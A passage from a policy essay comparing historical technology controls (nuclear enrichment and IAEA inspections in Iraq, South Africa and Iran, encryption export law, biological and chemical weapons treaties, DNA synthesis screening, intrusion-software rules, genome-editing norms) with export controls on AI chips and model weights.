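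The evidence on demand is also limited. According to Montgomery, a lack of motivation helped to keep Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond early exploration, and Brazil and Argentina from going much further. He adds that motivation is inherently difficult to study. Motivation is also partly a response to controls. A government that expects a bomb to take fifteen years, cost billions and bring sanctions will be less motivated to build one than a government that could have one within a year. Some of the restraint that looks political may therefore result from the difficulty of getting fissile material.

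### Laser enrichment

Centrifuges may not be the last technology to make enrichment easier. Laser enrichment separates uranium-235 from uranium-238 using light that uranium-235 absorbs and uranium-238 mostly does not. Acton describes one version, Silex, which an Australian company developed and General Electric bought the rights to in 2006. General Electric's joint venture with Hitachi claimed that a Silex plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. If so, a secret Silex plant might be even harder to find than a secret centrifuge plant.

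In 2009 the joint venture applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to build a commercial plant. The commission considered whether the company would protect classified information and left all other questions about proliferation to the rest of the executive branch, which ignored them. Acton writes that the company was the only body with detailed knowledge of the process to study the proliferation risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The commission granted the licence in September 2012.

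Acton is concerned that nobody weighed the risks of the licence. He doesn't claim that granting it was a mistake, since a refusal might have led the Australian company to take the technology to another country, and important facts about the process were secret. He describes three strategies that advanced nuclear states have used with new technologies: developing a technology and refusing to share it, developing it and selling it under conditions such as inspection, or refraining from developing it and encouraging others to do the same. The United States has mostly followed the third strategy with plutonium reprocessing since 1976, but it never made a deliberate choice about Silex.

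Laser enrichment had not yet weakened any control when Acton wrote. The American enrichment corporation had abandoned an earlier laser programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, and General Electric and Hitachi had not decided whether to build their plant more than three years after receiving the licence. If laser enrichment becomes practical, inspectors will be able to measure uranium as easily as before, but they will have fewer clues about where to measure it.

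### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in the 1980s, and the IAEA inspected the material that Iraq declared. Inspectors could have accounted for all the declared uranium and still missed the covert centrifuge programme that, according to Wood and colleagues, Iraq began in the summer of 1987. The programme made little progress until several disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq then built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it just before the Gulf War of January 1991.

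Inspectors had much wider powers after the war but still took years to uncover everything. General Hussein Kamel, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected in 1995. Iraq then handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents, 17 tonnes of high-strength steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges.

The discoveries in Iraq led supplier states to tighten export controls and contributed to the Additional Protocol of 1997. The protocol helps inspectors detect undeclared work, but only in states that accept it. Iran kept its centrifuge programme secret for more than 15 years, until outsiders revealed it in 2002. It then signed an additional protocol and complied voluntarily for a while, but never ratified it. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states adopted the controls they were willing to agree on,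 not the most foolproof ones available.

Iraq does not clearly support either side of the argument. Its government wanted the bomb, export controls failed to keep out foreign expertise, and inspectors missed the work. War interrupted the programme, so no one knows whether Iraq's engineers would have succeeded.

### South Africa

South Africa is a much clearer case of a political decision. It developed its own method of enriching uranium and had built six bombs by the end of the 1980s. President F. W. de Klerk's government then dismantled them, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and publicly revealed the programme in 1993. Montgomery describes South Africa as the only state that truly possessed nuclear weapons and gave them up.

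South Africa already had enough material for its bombs, so a shortage cannot explain why it gave them up. By then, Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to end its international isolation as it dismantled apartheid. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave the bombs to a government led by the African National Congress.

Uranium still mattered after South Africa decided to give up its nuclear weapons. The government melted down the weapon cores but kept the highly enriched uranium under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors could then compare the stock with the enrichment plant's production records. They could not have checked in this way whether South Africa still knew how to build a bomb.

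Jenkins argues more broadly that politics limited the spread, citing the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2014, he counted only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining. He wrote that all but Iraq and Syria chose or were persuaded to stop well short of a weapon. North Korea is hard to reconcile with that claim because it joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Khan's centrifuges did not speed up that first bomb, which used plutonium.

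### Iran since June 2025

IAEA inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). Iran was the only state without nuclear weapons that enriched uranium to 60 per cent. The IAEA estimated that by 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. If all of it were enriched to 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten of the IAEA's significant quantities.

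Very little enrichment work remained. Taking one bomb's worth of this uranium to 90 per cent requires about 130 separative work units, just over 2 per cent of the work needed from natural uranium. These figures come from the separative-work formula, assuming tails of 0.3 per cent. About 500 centrifuges of the early Pakistani type could do the work in a month. Kemp considers a plant of that size hard to detect.

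Inspectors had gaps in their knowledge of Iran's nuclear work even before the bombing of June 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. The United States later joined the 12-day campaign, which destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

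Iran has since refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites. CNA's *UN watchdog calls on Iran to urgently allow 'long overdue' uranium stockpile* reported that by November 2025 the IAEA had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the material there. When the record from seals, cameras and visits is interrupted in this way, inspectors have to find the material and measure it again.

Satellites could fill only part of the gap. A confidential IAEA report from February, described in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026), confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in a tunnel complex at Isfahan. Satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance but could not show what the vehicles carried. By June the agency was telling member states that it could not give the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile, according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution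 demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). It also could not verify 8,599.6 kilograms of low enriched uranium.

Iran's new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, and inspectors' access became part of the wider dispute. In June, Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, then said inspections would go ahead (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*), but they had not resumed at the bombed sites by late November.

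In September the IAEA board voted 23 to three to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The formal reason was the older dispute over uranium traces. Russia and China can veto any sanctions. Iran's ambassador argued that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible", according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, accused the attackers of disrupting inspections and then using the disruption against Iran. Inspectors were visiting almost every day until the bombing, which supports his account of the cause. But by November Iran was making the inspectors' return conditional on a permanent end to the war and other demands, so safety was no longer the only obstacle.

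The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, 2026). Inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr nuclear power station. They still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material (CNA, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

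None of this proves that Iran is building a bomb. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA had found no indication of a systematic weapons programme. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, mainly because of international pressure. If these assessments were right, Iran was able to enrich uranium for a bomb for years but chose not to make one.

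Kemp's emphasis on motives fits that history well, but motives are much harder to inspect than uranium. While inspectors had access, they could check whether Iran was moving its most dangerous material towards a weapon. With access, they could measure that material as well now as in June 2025, but other governments have to judge Iran's intentions without knowing where the uranium is.

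## What happened where there was no scarce material to control?

The dispute over Iran's stockpile is about a known number of kilograms. Governments have also tried, with widely varying results, to control encryption, disease agents, poisons and hacking tools, which people can copy, grow or buy. American export law failed to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad, and a ban on biological weapons did not prevent the Soviet Union from running a huge programme to make them. Yet most states that admitted to having chemical weapons destroyed them in front of inspectors, although many of the ingredients are ordinary industrial goods.

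### Encryption and export law

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method called public key cryptography. Each person gives out one key freely and keeps a matching key secret, so strangers can write to each other securely without first sending a key by courier. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, feared losing access to them.

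*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, describes the NSA's first attempts to limit the spread of cryptography. The agency asked the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography, without success. It then told an engineering society that a conference on the subject would break arms export rules, which led to hearings in Congress. In 1979 the NSA began talking openly to academics, who agreed to let it review some research on security grounds.

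That agreement weakened as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. The government treated encryption products as munitions and decided what companies could export by the length of the key. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that in 1994 the government refused most applications to export software with keys longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number, so trying every value of a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as trying every value of a 40-bit key. The limit was precise and easy to check, but officials had no way to retrieve a copy of the software once it had left the country.

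In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A Senate bill had included a non-binding call for manufacturers to give the government access to encrypted messages. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he told a federal court he wanted the public to have strong encryption before it became illegal. PGP soon spread abroad. American customs officials investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without charges.

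Printed books exposed a further weakness in the law. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department whether he could export a cryptography textbook and a floppy disk containing the same source code. The department allowed the book but not the disk. MIT Press then published the PGP source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. In 1997 activists took 12 volumes of code for the next version to Norway and began scanning the 6,000 pages, as The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported. Somebody had already put a copy on a Dutch server, so the activists were scanning the books to stay within the law.

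Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* called the export law unenforceable because the technology was already circulating worldwide. Kehl and colleagues cite a count showing that by June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries made or distributed encryption products. These products were on average comparable in quality to American ones. That September, the Clinton administration announced that it would remove nearly all limits on exporting retail encryption.

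Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the global spread of strong encryption, although determined users could still get it, and those were probably the users who worried the NSA most. The controls also did lasting damage. Some companies had built weak "export-grade" keys into their products to satisfy the rules, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still force many browsers and websites to use those keys. Kehl and colleagues wrote for an organisation that campaigns for strong encryption, but their account of this damage doesn't depend on their politics.

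### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed a built-in control for telephones called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, but the government would keep a copy of each chip's key. Two agencies would each hold half of the key and release it when police had legal authority for a wiretap. Every call would also carry an encrypted copy of its own temporary key, which officials could unlock with the chip's key.

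Adoption of the chip was voluntary. The government offered to buy many of the devices that used it and to let manufacturers export them. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that AT&T was the only company to make a full product with the chip. The product sold for over $1,000 and replaced a model to which the government had no key. When officials asked for public comments on the scheme, two of the 320 they received were positive.

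In 1994, Blaze, who then worked for AT&T, discovered that a user could keep Clipper's strong encryption while making the government's access useless. *The New York Times* reported the discovery on its front page. But he thinks even a flawless chip would have failed. Software could increasingly encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required people to buy expensive hardware. Criminals had even less reason to choose Clipper, because the government had announced that it held the keys.

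*A Milestone in Encryption Control* instead argues that the decisive factor was the industry's warning that government-held keys would limit the growth of American technology companies abroad. Both explanations can be true, because foreign customers could refuse an American product with a government key only if they had alternatives. A control built into hardware works only if users have no good way to do the job without that hardware, and this condition also matters for AI chips.

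Encryption initially hindered the police less than they had feared. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They could often obtain the unencrypted messages from a computer at one end. These figures predate 2014, when Apple and Google announced encryption for all new phones, prompting the FBI to renew its complaints.

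### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

Counting is also much less useful for microbes than for uranium. Acton explains that nuclear accounting works because the mass of each isotope stays the same unless the material goes into a reactor. Microbes multiply, so a state could keep a tiny sample and grow more later. Having the equipment doesn't clearly show intent either, since vaccine makers use much of it too. The convention therefore relies on the purpose of the work, which is hard to judge from outside.

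The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Other governments had suspected as much, but the convention gave them no right to visit Soviet sites. They could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

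The United States, by contrast, gave up its biological weapons in 1969 under President Richard Nixon, before the convention existed. It had no shortage of microbes, and neither superpower's choice depended on access to materials.

Inspectors with enough power can find evidence of a biological programme. In the 1990s United Nations inspectors in Iraq noticed that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq had accepted intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire after losing a war, and few states would agree to such inspections otherwise.

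From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed that year. It argued that inspections would miss a determined cheat while exposing defence research and companies' trade secrets. The objection was serious, because looking at a fermenter might tell an inspector less than it could tell a commercial rival. Supporters thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier.

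Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members ended what Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, calls a "21-year-old deadlock". The working group set up that year failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). CBW Events (2026) counts 50 working days that the group had spent on the substance before its August 2026 session. At the end of that session, the secretariat marked 93.5 per cent of the draft text green or yellow, with green meaning agreed, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

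The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) sets the group's last session for 7 to 11 December. Bencini warned in August that the whole process "risks imploding" if members cannot agree. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft's text on verification mostly concerns what later discussions might cover.

### Can DNA suppliers act as a chokepoint?

Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. *DNA synthesis screening* uses these orders as a chokepoint. The company's software compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a specialist examines the order, and the company checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009, whose members agree to screen orders and customers.

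A commentary from the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, calls the tools for making and reading DNA potential chokepoints because few companies manufacture some of their components. But it adds that no other industry is as concentrated as semiconductors. One weakness of screening DNA orders is that it costs money, so a supplier that skips it can charge less. Each company also normally sees only its own orders, and benchtop machines let laboratories make DNA themselves.

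Screening software also looks for resemblance to known threats, which is an imperfect guide to what a sequence does. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), a team led by Microsoft researchers, used AI to redesign known harmful proteins and found that some screening programs missed many of the new versions. Updated programs caught most of them, but not all. The team did not make the proteins, so it's unclear how many would have worked.

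At the start of 2026, no law in the United States, Britain or the European Union required every supplier to screen. Under a 2024 American framework, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 an executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline. Britain had published voluntary guidance. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025, but the European Parliament and member states still had to approve it. Unless the law requires every supplier to screen, customers can go to one that doesn't.

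### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines inspections of physical goods with a ban based on purpose. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner has it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity suit that purpose. For example, it allows a water company to buy chlorine but bans an army from using it to poison people.

Inspectors could not check every chemical plant for every possible misuse, so the convention also lists chemicals in three *schedules*. Schedule 1 covers those with almost no peaceful use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses. Schedule 3 includes chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. States declare the plants that handle significant amounts, and the Organisation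 for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and OPCW inspectors verified their destruction, which ended in July 2023 when the United States finished eliminating its stockpile. It helped that an army needs large quantities of chemicals for a battlefield, which makes its stocks easier to find and count than microbes, even if the ingredients are common.

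Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, and the ban on hostile purposes covers chemicals that are not on them. Novichok nerve agents were not on any schedule when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Members added the group to Schedule 1 the following year.

Syria shows how a government can cheat on both parts. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had since used sarin and chlorine. The sarin meant that Syria had either hidden some of its stock or made more. Chlorine is too widely used for a schedule to help much. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government cooperated, and the British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement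 of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction of 42 munitions in August 2026. Other munitions from Assad's programme had still not been destroyed, 13 years after he promised to give them up.

Britain regards Russia as the gravest threat to the convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, blames Russia for the Salisbury attack and accuses its army of using riot control agents in Ukraine. Russia denies breaking the convention. Police may use riot control agents such as tear gas, but armies may not use them as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples that Ukraine supplied from the front, but identifying who used it requires a separate investigation.

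The convention also lets any member demand a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site in another member state at short notice. Inspectors had the legal power to carry one out, but no government had been willing to request one by the end of 2025.

### The trouble with defining intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added controls related to *intrusion software*, after European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. Roughly, the definition covers software that evades a device's defences to take or change data, or to make a program follow outside instructions.

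Members tried to protect security researchers by controlling the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The wording still covered ordinary security work. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes code to prove it is real, then sends the code to a company abroad that can fix it. Firms also buy attack tools to test their own networks.

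The American government published a draft rule in May 2015, but the security industry objected so strongly that the government withdrew it and sought changes to the definition. In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American version took effect in 2022.

An inspector can measure uranium's enrichment level, and an export official in the 1990s could check the length of an encryption key. Attack code has no comparable property that reveals whether its owner will use it to repair a system or spy on someone. The exemptions therefore depend on purpose, as the chemical weapons ban does, but Wassenaar has no inspectors and leaves licensing decisions to each government.

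A better definition would not solve this last problem. Israel, which follows Wassenaar's lists without being a member, licensed NSO Group to export its Pegasus spyware, and some of NSO's government customers used it against journalists and political opponents. The export licence worked as intended in that case, and Israel approved the sale.

### Skill as a barrier

Khan's centrifuge customers struggled partly because they lacked the designers' tacit knowledge. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) interviewed American weapon designers, who relied heavily on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers retired without training successors, some of this knowledge could disappear even though the documents survived, and a later government would have to reinvent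 it. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that capable newcomers could recover a basic design quickly, though its participants never had to build one.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2014) makes a similar argument about biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She compares state programmes with that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and finds that success depended on teams with hands-on skill who worked together for a long time. Secrecy made this harder because it separated people who needed to learn from each other. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. It turned to sarin and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995.

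Skill could be the barrier missing from Bostrom's thought experiment, but the evidence is limited. Aum was one badly run organisation, so its failure is weak evidence of what a better-managed group could do. The Soviet programme had enough staff and time to overcome the same difficulties. The need for skill may therefore be a strong barrier for small groups but only delay states.

Skills also become easier to acquire. Suppliers sell kits for procedures that once took long practice, machines automate others, and contract laboratories do the work for a fee. AI systems that help people troubleshoot experiments could speed this up, although written advice cannot fully replace practice.

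Governments have little direct control over skill. They cannot lock it in a vault or stop an expert from teaching someone else, but they can make it less attractive to sell. In the 1990s, the United States, Japan, the European Union and Russia tried to do this by funding civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists through a centre in Moscow. This institutional control on people depended on the scientists' willingness to take part.

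### Restraint on genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo in a way that the resulting child can pass on. CRISPR-Cas9, the usual tool, is widely available, and no treaty or inspectorate limits its use on embryos worldwide. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on using it to create babies until they could agree on how to do so safely and ethically.

They had a successful precedent. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and worried that modified microbes might cause cancer. According to Vermeer, they voluntarily paused some experiments, then met at Asilomar, California, in 1975. About 140 people attended, including lawyers, journalists and a Soviet delegation. They agreed that the work should continue under specific restrictions. An organiser later wrote that laboratories everywhere had observed the pause.

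The restraint on editing embryos lasted about three years. In 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Some other researchers had known about the project and not stopped it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. Scientists again called for a moratorium, but this time many leading researchers thought it unnecessary or unhelpful.

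By the end of 2025, nobody had confirmed the birth of an edited child outside He's project, which produced three. Many laboratories could attempt the procedure, so this is a reasonably good record, but it is weak evidence that norms alone are enough. Laws in many countries also ban the practice, and anyone attempting it needs a fertility clinic and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. Demand is limited too, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can test their embryos and choose an unaffected one. Several American start-ups were working on embryo editing by 2025, so the norm may soon come under more pressure.

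Asilomar is a purer example of voluntary restraint, but a much less demanding one, because a small group of scientists only had to wait until they agreed on safety rules.

### RAND's comparison with AI

Vermeer compared four technologies to see which offers the best model for governing AI. The table gives his ratings and summarises his view of the outcomes.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
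|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outcome of governance | Mostly successful | Mostly successful | A cautionary tale | Success at Asilomar, failure in 2018 |

He concludes that non-physical assets are much harder to govern, and warns against relying on restricting who can get software or model weights. If AI needs large resources and hardware that authorities can monitor, he thinks nuclear governance could be a useful model, but only if governments agree that the danger is serious. If AI is dangerous but easy to develop, his model is genetic engineering, where scientists built a consensus on the risks.

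The comparison is weak evidence for a general rule, though the warning about software is sensible. Encryption is the only one of his four cases without a physical asset to control, and it was unusual in other ways. Businesses wanted it badly, free-speech law made the controls hard to defend in court, and many experts believed strong encryption made the public safer. Controls on a technology that most of its users consider dangerous would face less opposition.

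Vermeer deliberately leaves biological weapons out of his genetic engineering case, and he doesn't examine chemical weapons. Both would complicate the pattern. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention define their bans by purpose in almost the same way, and both cover ingredients with many peaceful uses. Only the chemical convention has inspectors, partly because the American chemical industry supported inspections while drug companies were wary of them.

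His account of encryption also gives politics a large role. The NSA's 1979 agreement with academics worked for a while, even though the mathematics was no more physical then than in the 1990s. By the time the controls collapsed, companies and ordinary computer users wanted encryption for themselves and no longer agreed that the government should decide who could have it.

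## Can AI chips be controlled as fissile material is?

Encryption software escaped American export law because anyone could copy it. An advanced AI chip is a physical object that very few companies can make, so a government can at least try to decide who gets one. The United States has been trying since October 2022, mainly to hold back China. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, but smugglers have moved many chips. Estimates of how many were smuggled in a single year differ by more than a factor of ten, which makes them far less precise than the IAEA's accounts of plutonium.

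### Where the chokepoints are

Nvidia designs AI chips but does not manufacture them. Design is the most open step in the supply chain, since Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei also design them. Manufacturing is much harder to enter.

*Lithography* machines use light to print circuits on silicon. The smallest detail a machine can print is roughly:

smallest detail ≈ *k* × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures the range of angles over which the optics gather it, and *k* depends on the process. Engineers struggle to push *k* much below 0.3. At that value, an older deep-ultraviolet machine, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, can print details of about 43 nanometres. An extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an NA of 0.33, can print details of about 12 nanometres. It produces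 its light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Only ASML builds EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China.

A factory without EUV can print a layer in several passes, each with a slightly different pattern. Each extra pass adds cost and another chance of a defect. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's AI processors this way, using a process comparable to one that TSMC introduced in 2018.

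The processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. A language model has to read its active weights from memory to produce each piece of text, so memory speed often limits how fast it answers. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, enough to read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times. *Advanced packaging* then joins the processor and the memory on a shared base. TSMC also does most of this packaging for AI chips.

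| Step | Leading suppliers | China's position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML (Netherlands) | A prototype that had not yet made a working chip |
| Advanced processors | Three: TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | SMIC, several years behind and without EUV |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | CXMT, working on older generations |
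| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with Intel, Samsung and specialist firms as alternatives | Several companies with less capacity |

A country that wants to make competitive AI chips on its own has to master all of these steps, and a delay at any one of them holds up the rest. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some private analysts expected several times as many, partly because TSMC had accidentally supplied Huawei with processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) ordered through an intermediary. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, put the number of dies at more than two million. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so the stockpile could have supplied about a million chips if Huawei had found enough memory for them.

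### A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare making chips with mining uranium, and training a model with enriching it. A trained model may fall below or above some dangerous level of ability, just as enriched uranium may be reactor fuel or bomb material. Training and enrichment are both slow, expensive and possible to monitor. Serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images help to track nuclear material, and Sastry and colleagues think similar methods could work for chips.

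They also correct their own analogy between chips and uranium. Uranium is the material being processed, so its counterpart is the data that passes through a chip. A single chip therefore corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

The IAEA's material balances and environmental samples work only on a material, and computation leaves no residue to weigh or sample. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as one that has run weather forecasts. Controlling chips is therefore closer to controlling centrifuge exports, the part of the nuclear system that Khan's network evaded.

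Chips are easier to control in one respect, because an EUV machine is far harder to copy than the basic centrifuges that Kemp studied, as China's long effort to copy one suggests.

Chips also give off no radiation, so they are harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and borders. Highly enriched uranium can also be hard to detect, because it radiates weakly and smugglers can shield it. But customs officers have no instrument that distinguishes AI servers from ordinary ones, so they have to rely on labels and paperwork or open the crate.

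The most serious difference from fissile material arises after a model is trained. According to Sastry and colleagues, nuclear proliferation has no equivalent to the release of a model's weights, which lets anyone with moderate skill in machine learning skip the training. Chip controls can therefore limit who trains a model, but a single leak or release of its weights can still spread the capability.

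Sastry and colleagues nevertheless find the nuclear record encouraging, because nobody has committed an act of nuclear terrorism in nearly 80 years, and they give the control system some of the credit. They also accept, citing the researcher Ian Stewart, that its institutions grew piecemeal out of international crises. The Additional Protocol, for example, followed the discoveries in Iraq. Setting up a similar system for chips before any disaster would mean doing something that the nuclear powers did not manage.

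### Kahn and Horowitz's objections

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. They argue that AI is much more general, has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, and gains strategic value gradually rather than all at once.

They are clearly right that AI has more general uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published a related objection, that AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes. That line is less sharp than the objection suggests, because enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Still,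 an inspector can infer something about an owner's plans from highly enriched uranium, but not from a crate of H100s.

AI chips are rare, even though they have many uses. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A controller could therefore restrict them without affecting phones, cars or office computers. Because AI is so general, refusing someone chips also blocks harmless uses, which is a drawback of restricting them but does not make them harder to withhold.

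On excludability, Kahn and Horowitz point to large-scale smuggling and argue that the dominance of a few firms is temporary. They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. This is a good test, but they overstate how well the nuclear regime meets it, because a state that can build its own centrifuges does not need the cartel. EUV machines met the test better in 2025 than centrifuges have for decades. Finished chips meet it less easily because companies sell them by the million to private buyers around the world.

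Their argument about gradual value counts both for and against chip controls. Even one old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes more useful as it improves. This makes it hard to define a "significant quantity" of chips whose loss would count as a failure, but it also makes partial control more useful. A state that loses half of a ten-bomb stockpile is still a nuclear power, but a company that loses half its chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. If the danger is one particular ability, such as helping a novice to make a pathogen, the value is less gradual and the nuclear comparison fits better. The AI Frontiers essay allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might also give its creator a lasting advantage, although it calls the concept unproven.

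Other critics focus on the finished models. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export-Control the Future* describes AI as starting to look "less like uranium and more like malware". The comparison with malware fits a model that anyone can download, but nobody can duplicate a chip by copying a file, so the comparison leaves open whether controls on chips could limit training.

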